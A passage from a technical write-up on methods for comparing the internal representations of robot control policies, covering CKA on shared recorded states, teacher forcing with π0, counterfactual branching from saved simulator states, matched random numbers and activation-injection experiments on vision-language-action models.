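If each sample is a whole episode instead, the score doesn't depend on how long the policy hovers, but it still depends on the share of episodes in which the policy hovers at all. Grant and colleagues include frequency because a feature that is rarely among the top 64 has little opportunity to affect the robot's actions. Counting frequency therefore makes the score useful for choosing which features of a single policy to test.

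They also report each feature's total activation over time to show which layers carry each concept most strongly. This total depends even more directly on behaviour. If one policy takes twice as long as another to open a drawer, a feature that is on throughout will have twice the total.

Jin and colleagues compare two ways of scoring features. One is a feature's average activation over the whole task, which rises with the time spent in states that activate it. The other measures whether the feature spikes, switches on or switches off within a short window around an event. They subtract the window's mean and average within each rollout before averaging across rollouts, so the time between events has little influence on the score. On OpenVLA, intervening on features chosen with the event score had the strongest effects on behaviour. In a comparison of policies, this score would remove much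 of the effect of one policy hovering for longer, but both policies would still have to reach the event. If a policy never grasps the block, none of its features can get a score for grasping.

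## Does running every policy on the same recorded states solve the problem?

The simplest remedy is to record one set of observations and run every network on all of them, so that the policies no longer choose their own inputs. This removes the visitation term, as a fixed test set does for image classifiers. Researchers can then compute CKA on correctly paired rows and train every network's probes and feature dictionaries on the same states. But they still have to choose the states, and the same two networks can look nearly identical on one set and quite different on another.

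### The procedure

To build a shared evaluation set, the researcher chooses a source of states, such as 50 rollouts of policy A, and saves every input that any of the policies takes (camera images, joint angles and the instruction). They then run each policy's network on every frame and save the activations of the chosen layer. Feeding a network the frames of a trajectory in order is called teacher forcing, which means the next frame comes from the recording regardless of the action the network outputs.

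The actions B outputs on A's frames are worth saving, even though they are never executed. They give the share of frames on which B would have acted differently from A, which is the disagreement rate ε in the bound on how far two policies' rollouts can diverge. If ε is very small and the task is short, B's own rollouts will cover much the same states as A's. If ε is large, a comparison on A's states may not describe how B works when it runs on its own.

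### Teacher forcing with π0

Ruiz and colleagues used this procedure to study what π0 forgets as it learns new tasks. In each of four LIBERO suites, they fine-tuned it on ten tasks in turn, mixing in stored frames from earlier tasks, and saved a checkpoint after each. They tested the checkpoints on the original scenes and on LIBERO-Plus, which alters the same tasks in seven ways, including the lighting, the camera angle and the robot's starting pose.

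In the original scenes, π0 showed almost no forgetting. Its success rate on earlier tasks fell by an average of 0.026 in one suite and rose slightly in the other three. In the altered scenes, the rate fell by an average of 0.16 to 0.48 and often dropped to nearly zero after one or two more tasks.

To see whether the representations had changed too, they compared the checkpoint that had just learned a task with later ones. They recorded trajectories from a reference checkpoint and fed the same frames to both networks, rather than computing CKA in closed loop, where the checkpoints behave differently and soon see different scenes. They also fixed the starting noise and used only the first refinement step. π0 plans a new chunk of actions after executing five, so they saved activations once per chunk. They then calculated CKA separately for each scene and averaged the scores.

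They report little drift in the original scenes. In the altered scenes, the result depended on the part of the network:

| Part of π0 | Drift in altered scenes compared with original scenes |
|---|---|
| Vision encoder | Almost the same, with CKA at most 0.02 apart |
| Combined vision and language | Slightly but consistently greater |
| Action module | Much greater, and more variable between tasks |

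However, the two kinds of scene had different reference policies. For the original scenes, all the trajectories came from the final checkpoint. For the altered scenes, each task's trajectories came from the checkpoint that had just learned that task. Ruiz and colleagues made this choice because no single set of checkpoints succeeded often enough in both kinds of scene. They acknowledge that the difference is significant and advise caution about the size of the CKA gap.

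They give two reasons to think that the choice of frames doesn't fully explain the gap. One is that the vision encoder received the same frames as the other parts but showed almost no gap. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because if fine-tuning hardly changed the encoder, its CKA would be close to 1 on almost any frames. The encoder's result then wouldn't show how strongly the choice of frames affects parts that did change.

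The other reason is that the same tasks and checkpoints drifted most under all seven alterations, with mean correlations between 0.64 and 0.84 depending on the suite. Maximum mean discrepancy, measured without teacher forcing, gave a similar result. This supports the pattern within the altered scenes. But all seven alterations used the same rule for choosing the reference, and the original scenes used a different one, so agreement among the alterations can't show how much of the gap between original and altered scenes comes from the change of rule. A more direct check would be to record the original scenes again with the altered scenes' rule, for the tasks where that is possible.

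When a checkpoint succeeds in the original scene and fails in the altered one, it moves the arm to different places in the two scenes. The measured maximum mean discrepancy therefore includes a difference in the states visited, even though the network is the same. This weakens Ruiz and colleagues' argument that teacher forcing is unnecessary here because each comparison involves a single checkpoint.

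The number of frames also affects the scores. An episode in the Spatial suite lasts at most 220 steps, so sampling every fifth step gives about 44 rows. Two unrelated layers with participation ratios of 10 would then score about 0.23 by the formula for randomly paired rows, compared with about 0.10 in LIBERO-10, where episodes can last 520 steps. Comparing raw CKA between suites therefore requires care, even when every row is correctly paired.

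Ruiz and colleagues also trained linear probes on each checkpoint's activations in the original scenes and tested them in the altered scenes. These transferred probes did worse than probes trained and tested within either kind of scene in 96.6% of cases for the hand's position and 92.9% for the object's. For the object, the median R² after transfer was −1.32 in the combined vision and language features and −3.33 in the action module. Because probes trained on the altered scenes recovered much of the accuracy, Ruiz and colleagues conclude that the information is still there, but in a form that the original probes can't decode. A narrow range of positions can also make R² very negative, so the size of the drop is harder to interpret than its direction.

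All these results come from one model and one training seed, but they show that teacher forcing works on a large robot policy and that it can be hard to find one reference policy that suits every condition.

### Two encoders that score 0.50 or 0.99

A small example shows how much the reference states can matter. Network A has two neurons, which encode the gripper's sideways position x and the block's orientation y. Network B also has a neuron for x, but its other neuron encodes z, the position of a cup on the table. If x, y and z vary independently with variances v_x, v_y and v_z, only the two x neurons rise and fall together, and linear CKA becomes

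CKA = v_x² / √((v_x² + v_y²)(v_x² + v_z²))

With all three variances equal to 1, the score is 1/2 = 0.50. If the reference policy instead runs in scenes where the block is always nearly straight and the cup is always in nearly the same place, so that v_y and v_z are 0.1, the score for the same networks rises to 1/1.01 = 0.99. If v_y and v_z are 3, the score for those networks falls to 0.10.

Reducing a variance from 1 to 0.1 only narrows the range to about a third of its width, because variance is the square of the standard deviation. CKA then squares the variances. A fairly ordinary difference between two sets of demonstrations could therefore move the CKA score from "half similar" to "almost identical".

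Correlations can have the same effect. If all the variances are 1 but y and z have a correlation of ρ, the score is (1 + ρ²)/2. The score is 0.91 when ρ = 0.9, which could happen if whoever set up the scenes always turned the block towards the cup.

A linear probe for the block's orientation would detect the difference more reliably. If the block's orientation and the cup's position are independent, the probe has an R² of 1 in network A and 0 in network B, regardless of the variances of the two variables. But the researcher has to know to probe for orientation, and if the two variables have a correlation of ρ = 0.9, the probe would reach an R² of 0.81 in network B by using the cup's position.

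### Dog breeds and task phases

Vision researchers have held a competition based on this dependence. In the Re-Align workshop's 2026 challenge, one group of contestants had to choose 1,000 images that would give about 141 vision models the lowest possible average CKA. The winning entry, described in Re-Align Workshop's *Maximizing Representational Divergence via Semantic Restriction*, used only pictures of dogs and wild relatives such as wolves, and produced an average CKA of 0.446.

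The activations are the sum of two parts, X = M + W. Each row of M is the average activation for that image's category, and W contains the deviations from those averages. If the images show dogs, cars and furniture, the differences between categories are large and dominate CKA's similarity tables. These differences are similar across models because all the models are competent classifiers. If all the images belong to the same category, the rows of M are identical and centring removes them. CKA then depends on W, where the models differ more.

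*Dogs aren't Cars*, which presents the results of the challenge entries, concludes that CKA on a varied set of images measures shared competence at the task more than shared representation. It also reports that the models with the highest mutual CKA had the least capacity, and suggests that small networks are too limited to develop distinct representations.

The score of 0.446 probably overstates the effect of restricting the category alone, because the contestant also used 25 other models to search 6,250 pictures for the selection with the lowest CKA. Some category structure also remained, since the pictures covered 118 dog breeds that are separate categories in ImageNet, the image collection they came from. According to the Re-Align Workshop's *Announcing Accepted Re-align Challenge Reports*, the entries had only a light review.

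A larger study without such a search found that comparisons between pairs carry over to other datasets better than individual scores do. Ciernik, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, calculated CKA for every pair of 64 vision models on each of 23 image datasets, then checked whether the most similar pairs on one dataset were also the most similar on another. The average correlation was 0.756. It was highest for models trained without labels, and lower when one of the datasets contained medical scans or pictures of aircraft. A claim that policy A is more like B than like C may therefore hold on different states even when the scores change, though nobody has repeated this test with control policies.

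In a robot task, the phases correspond to the categories. In the two-encoder example, x could stand for the phase, such as reaching or lifting, with a variance of 4, and y and z for unrelated details, each with a variance of 1. Over whole episodes, CKA is 16/17, or about 0.94. Within a single phase, x is constant, so CKA is 0. Both numbers are correct, but a reader who saw only the 0.94 might assume the networks also represent the details of grasping similarly. Reporting CKA for each phase as well as for whole episodes would prevent this mistake.

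### Where the states can come from

The block-lifting policies A and B differ only in how strongly they respond to hovering, by 10 to 6. Their difference in average activation on any shared set is therefore 4 times the share of hovering frames in it. With an invented share for the demonstrations, the possible sources compare as follows:

| Source of states | Share hovering | Difference between A and B | Main cost |
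|---|---|---|---|
| A's rollouts | 0.30 | 1.2 | B may never have met some of the states |
| B's rollouts | 0.10 | 0.4 | A may never have met some of the states |
| Equal mixture of both | 0.20 | 0.8 | Up to half the states may be new to each policy |
| Human demonstrations | 0.05 | 0.2 | Few mistakes or recoveries |
| Planned, with equal time in all four phases | 0.25 | 1.0 | May include states that no policy reaches |

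Rollouts from one policy, A, are the easiest to collect. They suit questions about replacing A with another policy, B, such as whether an alarm built for A would respond to the same situations when used on B. But the comparison is uneven, because A reaches these states when it acts and B might not.

An equal mixture removes this asymmetry. For average activations, it gives the same representational term as Kitagawa's method, 0.8 in this example. But with ten policies that visit entirely different states, 90% of the frames would come from states that any given policy never visits. Adding an eleventh policy would also change the score between the first two, because it changes the pool.

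Pooling frames from both policies can also raise the CKA score. If A always approaches the block from the left and B from the right, the pooled frames form two visually distinct groups. Both networks will probably separate these groups, which raises the score just as mixing images of dogs and cars would. A researcher can detect this by also reporting CKA on each policy's frames separately.

The recorded states can also come from human demonstrations, which neither policy generated. If both policies learned by imitating the same demonstrations, both were trained on these states. But demonstrators rarely knock the block over or miss it three times in a row, so the set would contain few of the states in which policies differ most. Two networks might also match on demonstrations because they fitted the same training examples, so demonstrations that neither network trained on make a better test.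 For policies that learned by RL, there may be no demonstrations.

Planned coverage works best when the states are few enough to list. In *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026) trained two networks to find a goal in a maze, one as a deep Q-network and one with PPO. The architectures differed only in their output layers. The researchers then recorded both networks' activations in every state of the maze, so the trained agents' preferred routes couldn't affect the comparison.

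Both agents solved the maze, but the Q-network gave similar activations to states related by a symmetry of the maze, such as those in mirror-image corridors, while the PPO network gave similar activations to states with the same best action. Although 62% of the symmetric pairs share a best action, only 5% of the pairs that share a best action are symmetric, so symmetry can't explain why the PPO network grouped states by best action.

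Full coverage doesn't remove differences in what the agents experienced during training. To test the effect of those differences, Halvagal and colleagues trained a third type of agent on a smaller maze. It learned the values of actions, like the Q-network, but only from its current policy's experience, like PPO. Its representations resembled the Q-network's, which suggests that the learning objective matters more than how the agent collects data. The third agent and PPO would still have taken different routes while learning, so the control doesn't hold their experience fixed.

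Robots have far too many states to test them all. An arm with six joints and ten positions per joint has a million poses, not counting the positions of the block. A researcher can only sample these states, and choosing joint angles at random mostly produces poses that no competent policy would adopt.

However, a plan can separate variables that always occur together in rollouts. *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) distinguishes states that another agent could reach from states that require a change to the environment. States taken from another agent may differ in several ways at once, which makes it hard to identify the cause of a failure. Changing the environment lets the researcher vary one thing at a time. In the two-encoder example, turning the block while leaving the cup in place would break the correlation between y and z. Changing the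 environment could also put an agent at location 6 without its key, which *Breaking Habits* requires for a complete test of policy confounding.

### States that one policy has never met

Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023), in *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, measured how often trained policies fail when they start from states reached by other policies. They trained 160 policies, ten for each combination of four kinds of simulated robot and four algorithms. Each policy then took over in the middle of another policy's successful run. It failed if the simulator ended the episode early, usually because the robot fell.

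On the humanoid robot, PPO agents had a failure rate of 3.9% in their own runs and 81.6% after taking over from other PPO agents. For agents trained with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that encourages varied actions, the rate rose from 0.9% to 38.0%. Each agent had learned to balance in its own posture and often couldn't correct another agent's. On Ant, a four-legged robot that rarely falls, the PPO failure rate rose only from 1.0% to 3.5%.

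In a two-dimensional plot, the states that different Ant agents visited hardly overlapped, and Lan and colleagues report the same for all the robots. Such plots can exaggerate the gaps between groups. But if the Ant agents' states really were separate, then unfamiliar states don't always make a policy fail.

These behavioural failures also matter for representations. An agent's network wasn't trained on states the agent never visited, so its activations there depend on how it happens to extrapolate. If network B gives strange activations on A's frames, CKA will be low even if the two networks agree on every state both have encountered.

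For some policies, the critic's value estimates can help identify unfamiliar states. On the humanoid, a SAC critic's average estimate was about 590 in its own agent's states. In states from other SAC agents, it was 305 where the agent went on to succeed and 103 where it failed. A researcher could use these estimates to separate familiar frames from unfamiliar ones and report CKA for each group. However, the estimates vary widely, so they would be only a rough guide for any single frame.

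Restricting the comparison to states that both policies visit avoids extrapolation, but may leave very little to compare. The median pair of Boxing agents, for example, shared only 4% of their distributions. Reweighting the recorded states has the same limit, since it cannot add states that one policy never visited.

### Similarity that comes from the inputs

Even on familiar shared states, the structure of the inputs can raise the CKA score. The two scrambled networks that scored 0.99 were copies of ResNet-18, an image classifier, and Cui and colleagues ran them on 20 photographs. At the same layer, the original network and a version fine-tuned on the same kind of photographs scored only 0.95, although they were much more closely related than the scrambled pair.

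Their correction, deconfounded CKA, removes the part of each network's similarity table that the inputs predict. Let K⁰ be the similarity table of the raw images and K the table of a network's activations. A regression finds the multiple of K⁰ that best fits K:

α = Σ_ij K⁰_ij K_ij / Σ_ij (K⁰_ij)²

The remainder is K − αK⁰. For each network, they remove any negative eigenvalues from the remainder and rescale the rest, because CKA needs a valid similarity table. They then apply CKA to the two results. This reversed the order for the networks above, with the scrambled pair now scoring 0.43 and the related pair 0.72.

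We can see why this works by treating each table as a long list of numbers, or vector. Each network's vector might be three times K⁰ plus a remainder of the same length as K⁰, with the two remainders unrelated to K⁰ and to each other. Ignoring centring, CKA is then 9/(9 + 1) = 0.90. The regression finds α = 3 and removes 3K⁰ from each vector, which leaves two unrelated remainders and a score of 0.

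The correction helps mainly in early layers. Cui and colleagues also tested how often each score could distinguish 50 pairs of trained networks from pairs of random ones. In the fourth of eight blocks of layers, deconfounded CKA distinguished every trained pair, while ordinary CKA distinguished none or 28%, depending on how the researchers made the random networks. From the fifth block on, neither distinguished more than 4%. The networks in each pair had learned from different image collections, so their later layers may really have differed, and the low rates may not mean that the correction failed.

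K⁰ is harder to define for robot policies because their inputs combine images, joint angles and words, and the researcher has to decide how much each contributes to the similarity of two observations. Pixel similarity can also be misleading, because a moving arm changes much of the image while the first contact between finger and block changes little of it. Removing pixel similarity might remove similarity that comes from a real, shared representation of the arm's position, and keep similarity that comes from both networks recognising the phase of the task. A useful check that doesn't require K⁰ is to run untrained networks on the same frames. If they score almost as high as the trained pair, the trained pair's high score is weak evidence of shared learning.

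### Policies with memory

Two networks with memory can receive the same picture at step 40 and respond differently because of what they stored from the first 39 steps. Halvagal and colleagues warn that their state-by-state method fails for such networks, and also when an observation doesn't identify the state.

The safest method is to feed each network the whole recording from its first frame. Starting in the middle requires an initial value for the network's memory. RL researchers face the same problem when they train on stored sequences. Kapturowski (2019), in *Recurrent Experience Replay in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, studied how stored memory states become outdated as the network's weights change. *Reinforcement learning with world model* (2019) lists four options: start from zero, replay the whole episode, restore a saved memory state, or first run the network on some earlier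 frames (burn-in).

According to the same paper, restoring a saved state works better than burn-in for training one agent. But it doesn't help compare separately trained networks, because network B can't interpret a memory state saved from network A, just as neuron 1 in one network needn't correspond to neuron 1 in the other. Each network therefore has to build up its own memory state, either by processing the whole episode or through burn-in.

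The right length of burn-in depends on how long information persists in the network's memory. *Reinforcement learning with world model* used 10 steps, while *Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to be Slow* (2025) used a context of 160 steps, which serves a similar purpose. If a memory keeps half of its content at each step, about 0.1% of a wrong initial value remains after 10 steps. If it keeps 97%, about 74% remains after 10 steps and less than 1% after 160. A researcher can test whether a burn-in is long enough by starting the same network from two different memory states and checking whether its activations converge by the end.

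Some policies, such as the agents in *Analyzing the Dynamics of WSBM-based Echo State Networks using InputDSA*, also receive their own previous action as an input. Under teacher forcing, the researcher can keep the inputs identical by giving B the action that A took, but B's memory then reflects a history of actions it might never have chosen. If B instead receives the action it would have taken, the two networks' inputs are no longer the same, and B's action doesn't match the next recorded frame, which followed A's action.

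Recordings help with one problem in closed-loop comparisons. InputDSA, the method of Huang and colleagues, can fail in a closed loop because the network's state affects its next input. If the recording comes from policy A, policy B's activations can't affect the inputs B receives, which removes the feedback for B. But replaying the recording through A reproduces A's original inputs and memory states, with the same relationship between them. A recording from a third policy would therefore be fairer to both, though some of the relationship may remain if that policy is very similar to A or B.

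### Action chunks, sensors and bodies

Policies that act in chunks take in a new observation only when they plan. π0 did this after every five actions in the study by Ruiz and colleagues, while ACT would do it only about five times in a typical episode of Cowling's experiment. In a recording with one frame per five actions, most frames would therefore come from moments when ACT normally receives no image. If the researcher keeps only the frames at which ACT would plan, each episode contributes about five rows, so a reliable CKA score needs many more episodes.

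Policies that start from random noise can produce different activations even on the same recorded state. Checkpoints of one model can share the same noise, but a policy that predicts 50 actions can't share it with one that predicts 16, because their noise has different dimensions. The researcher could average the activations over many random draws, or compare layers that the noise doesn't reach. In π0, the noise doesn't reach the combined vision and language features, because they don't receive any information from the action module.

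Two policies with different sensors can be compared on the same states, even though they can't share observations. In a simulator, the researcher can freeze a scene and produce the image from each policy's own camera. The rows then match by state, and CKA can handle layers of different sizes. But the score reflects the sensors as well as the networks. If B's camera can't see behind the gripper, B can't represent a block hidden there, however similar its network is to A's. Calculating CKA between the two sets of raw images gives some idea of how much the sensors contribute. Retraining a policy of each type with both cameras, if possible, would be a cleaner test, although it would compare new networks rather than the original ones.

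Policies for different bodies don't share states. An arm with six joints can't take the exact pose of an arm with seven, so someone has to decide which poses correspond. Matching the position of the hand relative to the block is reasonable for a grasping task, but it ignores the elbow, which matters if the arm has to reach around an obstacle. Another researcher might match states by how far the task has progressed and get a different score from the same two networks.

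## What do counterfactual rollouts add?

Recorded states show whether two networks respond to the same input in the same way, but they don't show what the policies do next. Suppose networks A and B represent a missed grasp identically, but A then reopens its gripper and tries again, while B lifts an empty hand. A recording of A continues with A's second attempt, so the comparison never includes B's activations while it lifts the empty hand. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a similar point about actions: a fixed set of outside states is useful for comparing policies state by state, but it doesn't directly measure how differently they behave in deployment.

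In a counterfactual rollout, the researcher starts the policy from a state or condition it did not choose, holds everything else fixed, and lets it act. They can set the condition outside the network, by restoring a saved simulator state, or inside it, by replacing some of its activations.

### Branching from a saved state

The researcher runs a policy in a simulator and saves the complete state at, say, 500 moments. They restore each state, run policy A for k steps, and record the states it visits and its activations. Then they restore the same state and run policy B for k steps with the same random numbers, recording the same data. At every k, row i of both activation matrices comes from a branch that began in saved state i.

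At k = 0 the two networks receive identical inputs, as they would on a shared evaluation set. After that, each policy's actions affect its inputs, and as k grows each policy returns to its own visitation distribution.

A saved state has to include more than object positions. For simulated robots, *OPTS-TTPO* (2026) also saves the velocities, the elapsed time, the random number generator's state and the statistics used to rescale observations. When comparing separately trained policies, each policy needs the statistics from its own training. Giving B the statistics from A's training would change B's input even at k = 0.

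Some benchmarks make it easy to branch from the start of an episode. LIBERO comes with stored starting states, which *WorldFailBench* (2026) uses to pair scenes across policies. The same study could not pair episodes in RoboTwin, another simulated benchmark, because the accepted random seeds differed between policies.

*Policy Optimization with Sparse Global Contrastive Explanations* (2022) studies later moments by splitting a trajectory wherever two policies' most likely actions differ and lead to different next states. This finds disagreements quickly, but averaging over these branch points would exaggerate how fast the policies usually separate.

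### Why the random numbers should match

If a gust of wind hits only one of two branches, they separate even when the policies act identically. *Online Control via Counterfactual Tracking* (2026) gives a formal version of the remedy for linear systems. It runs every policy from the same starting state on the same sequence of disturbances:

x_{t+1} = F·x_t + G·u_t + w_t

Here x_t is the state, u_t the action and w_t the disturbance, while F and G are fixed matrices. Subtracting B's branch from A's gives the gap between them, δ_t:

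δ_{t+1} = F·δ_t + G·(u_t^A − u_t^B)

The disturbances cancel, and because δ_0 = 0, the gap stays at zero until the policies choose different actions. In a nonlinear simulator, the branches also remain identical until then, but the disturbances don't cancel afterward. If the policies disagree in at most 1% of A's branches at each step, at least 90% of the pairs are still in identical states at k = 10, by the same argument as the earlier bound on how far two policies drift apart.

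Statisticians call this technique common random numbers. *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (2026) estimates the value of an agent's action in a firefighting simulation by replaying a moment with and without it. On 32 saved moments, the variance of the estimate was 934 times larger when the two replays used separate random numbers instead of the same ones, so getting the same precision would take about 934 times as many replays. *Branch-and-Commit for Frozen RL Agents* (2026) found that most of the spread among an agent's branches came from random events in the environment rather than from the agent's choice of action.

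When policies choose actions at random, their random draws need to be matched too. In *CounterPlay*, Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026) restarted simulated cars from earlier points in failed drives and gave them different driving styles. At each step, they drew one random number u between 0 and 1 for each car and used it in every branch. If policy A brakes with probability 0.6 and policy B with probability 0.5, and each brakes when u is below its own probability, they act differently only when u falls between 0.5 and 0.6, which happens 10% of the time. With separate draws, they would act differently half the time.

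A single set of random numbers may still be unusually favourable to one branch. Wei and colleagues therefore reran each successful retry with fresh numbers before training on it. When comparing representations, a researcher can repeat all the branches with several sets of numbers, using each set for both A and B.

### Similarity as a function of k

Calculating CKA at each k gives a curve that shows visitation entering the comparison. The table below uses two invented pairs of policies.

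The two policies in the first pair have identical encoders, each with one neuron that follows the gripper's height, but they choose different actions. The starting heights have a variance of 1 across the saved states, and by step k each gripper has drifted by an independent amount with a variance of k/100. The correlation between the two signals is then 1/(1 + k/100), and CKA is its square. The second pair uses the two encoders that scored 0.50 in the earlier example, but its policies always choose the same actions, and the variances of x, y and z stay equal.

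| Steps after branching | Same encoder, different actions | Different encoders, same actions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| 50 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The pair with identical encoders looks more similar for about the first 41 steps, after which the order reverses. By step 100, the pair with different encoders looks twice as similar as the identical pair. The score for the pair with different encoders reflects its encoders alone only at k = 0.

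Real policies usually differ in both their encoders and their actions, so the researcher needs a second curve, made by running both networks on the frames from A's branches. For the first pair, this curve would stay at 1.00, which shows that the whole fall in the first curve comes from the policies visiting different states. If the second curve also falls, the networks respond differently to the later states.

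The difference in average activations splits into a representational term and a visitation term at every k. Suppose the block-lifting policies A and B branch when hovering begins. Their hovering features start at 10 and 6, and the difference of 4 is entirely representational. One step later, A is still hovering and B is closing its gripper, so the features are 10 and 0 and the difference is 10. Of this, 4 is representational, because network B would still give 6 on A's frame, and the other 6 comes from visitation.

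The curve needn't fall steadily, since two arms that separate while reaching may both end up holding the block. At large k, once the starting state has lost its influence, the score should settle near the score obtained by pairing the policies' own rollouts by time step. Keshari's ProcGen experiment showed that common timing alone can keep that score well above the random baseline. Comparing two runs of A with different random numbers gives a useful third curve. If it falls as fast as the curve for A and B, random events in the environment are enough to explain the fall.

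### Letting B continue from A's states

In the swap design, policies A and B each continue from saved states that the other reached. This can help explain why their visitation distributions differ. If B starts in A's states but soon returns to its usual ones, its own choices keep it in those states. If B instead continues much as A would have, an early chance event may have separated the two policies. Either explanation could apply to the two Qbert agents that reached the same top score while visiting largely different states.

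*Continuation-Guided LLM Evolution of Program Policies and Goal Compilers in Craftax* (2026) uses a swap design in a survival game, though its policies are computer programs rather than networks. A baseline program played 16,384 worlds, and the system saved the game state, the future random numbers and the program's memory the first time certain events occurred. Other programs then continued from those moments and reached the eighth floor, the goal, about 35 times as often as they would have from the beginning. Researchers could collect activations from rarely visited states in the same way.

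B may also fail in A's states, as the humanoid agents of Lan and colleagues often did. When a branch ends early, its row drops out of the comparison, and the rows left at large k come from states B could handle. The curve might then rise only because the difficult cases are gone, so researchers should report how many branches remain at each k.

Memory causes another difficulty. Wei and colleagues restored every car's memory along with the simulator, which works because the same network drives in every branch. A separately trained network B has to build its memory from earlier frames that A's actions produced, as it would with a recording. If A took three attempts to grasp the block and B always succeeds on its first, B's memory may be in a state that never occurs in its own rollouts. This alone could make similarity low in the first few steps.

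### When a restored state isn't quite the same

Simulators can't always restore a state exactly. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that in PhysX, the physics engine that RoboTwin uses, restored trajectories diverge by millimetres to centimetres once objects touch. This affects grasping, which may be the part of the task a researcher most wants to study.

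Zhou and colleagues avoided the problem by rebuilding the scene from its seed and replaying the recorded motor commands from the first physics step, which reproduced every episode bit for bit. A researcher could branch the same way, replaying A's commands up to the chosen moment and then letting B take over. If the branch points are spread evenly over 500-step episodes, replay adds an average of 250 steps per branch. LIBERO's software changes the physics solver's starting guess between steps, so they also had to record that guess and restore it during replay.

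Contact also makes small errors grow. An error of a thousandth of a millimetre that doubles at every step reaches about one millimetre after 10 steps and one metre after 20. *Coping With Simulators That Don't Always Return* (2020) describes this sensitivity in a MuJoCo example that tosses a capsule into a bucket. *PhysLDM* (2026) ran a simulator of soft objects twice from byte-identical inputs in each of 300 scenes. Most pairs of runs stayed close, but a substantial minority diverged, always after the object hit the ground. According to *GPUSimBench* (2026), graphics processors can add numbers in a different order on each run, and the resulting rounding differences build up when there is a lot of contact.

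Sometimes a simulator error determines the outcome. In one of Zhou and colleagues' episodes, a policy placed a can in a basket, and PhysX falsely detected an overlap between them. The can flew out, its speed jumping from 0.2 to 22 metres per second in a single physics step. If this happened in only one branch, the curve would fall for a reason unrelated to either network. A simple check is to run A twice from each saved state with the same random numbers. CKA between the two runs should be 1 at every k, so any fall comes from the simulator or an incomplete save.

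On a real robot, a researcher can put the objects back but can't restore hidden quantities such as friction. *Selecting Belief-State Approximations in Simulators with Latent States* (2025) shows that resetting to a wrong hidden state can give the correct next observation but wrong ones later. For example, a full carton and an empty one look alike until the arm lifts them. Agreement at k = 0 therefore doesn't guarantee that the branches began in the same state.

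### Replacing a policy's activations

Researchers can also intervene inside the network, as Grant and colleagues did with five VLAs and ACT, using a method called activation injection. They recorded a policy's activations while it successfully carried out one task (the source), then ran the same policy in the scene of another task (the destination). At every step, they replaced the activations in chosen layers with those from the same step of the source run and let the rest of the network run as usual.

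To find out which task the robot was following, they compared its action at each step, a_t, with the actions from normal runs of both tasks:

Δ_t = cos(a_t, a_t^source) − cos(a_t, a_t^destination)

The override rate is the share of steps with Δ_t above 0.05, after excluding near-ties, which are steps with Δ_t between −0.05 and 0.05. (The formula counts steps, but Grant and colleagues also describe the result for π0.5 as a share of episodes.) They also report rates that include the near-ties:

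| Model | Episodes | Override rate without near-ties | Override rate with near-ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 1,968 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| X-VLA | 3,150 | 99.8% | 39.5% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 1,079 | 96.4% | 77.9% |
| GR00T N1.5, a VLA for humanoid robots | 270 | 57.0% | 6.7%, from the hand's velocity |
| SmolVLA | 720 | 52.1% | 52.1%, one verdict per episode |

ACT's override rate was 0%, but its actions were bit-for-bit identical with and without the injection, so the rate doesn't show that ACT can resist injection.

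Near-ties make the rates hard to compare across models. They account for only 0.3% of the steps in π0.5 but 60.0% in X-VLA, so X-VLA's rate of 99.8% covers only about 40% of its steps. If its near-ties had split evenly between the two tasks, the rate over all steps would be about 70%. The reported rate is 39.5%, so almost none of the near-ties counted towards the source. A near-tie can occur because both tasks require the same movement at that moment, so the number of near-ties depends on the choice of tasks as well as on the model.

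The metric is also hard to interpret near 50%, because an injection that merely disrupts the policy can produce a similar rate. When Grant and colleagues injected a random direction of the same size into π0.5, its actions resembled neither task, but the override rate over 200 episodes was 45.5%. The average rates for SmolVLA and GR00T N1.5 are also close to 50%, but they combine very different results. In SmolVLA, injecting into the action module gave 78.6% and injecting into the vision-language part gave 25.6%. GR00T N1.5 ranged from 33.3% to 85.6% across LIBERO suites.

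The interventions also differed in strength. The one in π0.5 replaced a layer's entire output, whereas the one in SmolVLA replaced only one component of the output, so information about the current scene could still get through. This difference may explain some of the gap between 99.6% and 52.1%.

### What the injection into π0.5 shows

Grant and colleagues conclude that π0.5 stores movements as programs tied to fixed positions in the workspace. But they injected activations from a source run into the last two of the action module's 18 layers, at all 50 action positions. After that, the current scene can no longer affect the output. The model would then play back the source run's commands, so we would expect a high override rate whatever the earlier layers represent.

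A test with partial injections is more informative, because the current scene can still affect the action. When the activations were 25% source and 75% current, 4 of 35 episodes followed the source. With an equal mixture, 34 of 35 did. In a separate test, shuffling the source steps lowered the override rate from 100% to 87.0%, a smaller drop than one might expect if the steps were a stored sequence of movements.

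They repeated the full injection on a physical UR10e arm, with π0.5 trained on seven tabletop tasks. The test used two tasks, putting a soft toy in a bowl and stacking one block on another. When the arm was given the toy instruction but activations from the block task, it followed the block task in all 26 trials. With the tasks swapped, it followed the toy task in 18 of 26 trials, and the other eight went wrong only after it failed to grip the toy. Without injection, the arm never followed the task it hadn't been instructed to do, and with random directions injected, it did so once in 48 trials.

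In 50 further trials, the source object was placed 10 to 15 centimetres from its recorded position. With activations injected, the arm went to the old position every time, as it would if the recorded commands were played back. Without injection, the policy reached for the object in its new position. The trials therefore show that the injected activations carry fixed coordinates, but not that the policy normally ignores where objects are.

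The physical test also required matched random numbers inside the network. Like π0, π0.5 refines random noise into an action, and it uses the current noise to decide each correction. Injection fixes the corrections in advance, so they remove the source run's noise instead of the noise in the new run:

final action = source action + (new noise − source noise)

In two draws, the resulting error was 2.18 and 3.73, while the action had a size of 1.03. Grant and colleagues reused the source run's noise on the physical arm but not in the simulations. OpenVLA-OFT doesn't start from noise, so it doesn't have this error, which is another reason to be careful when comparing its rate with those of the other models.

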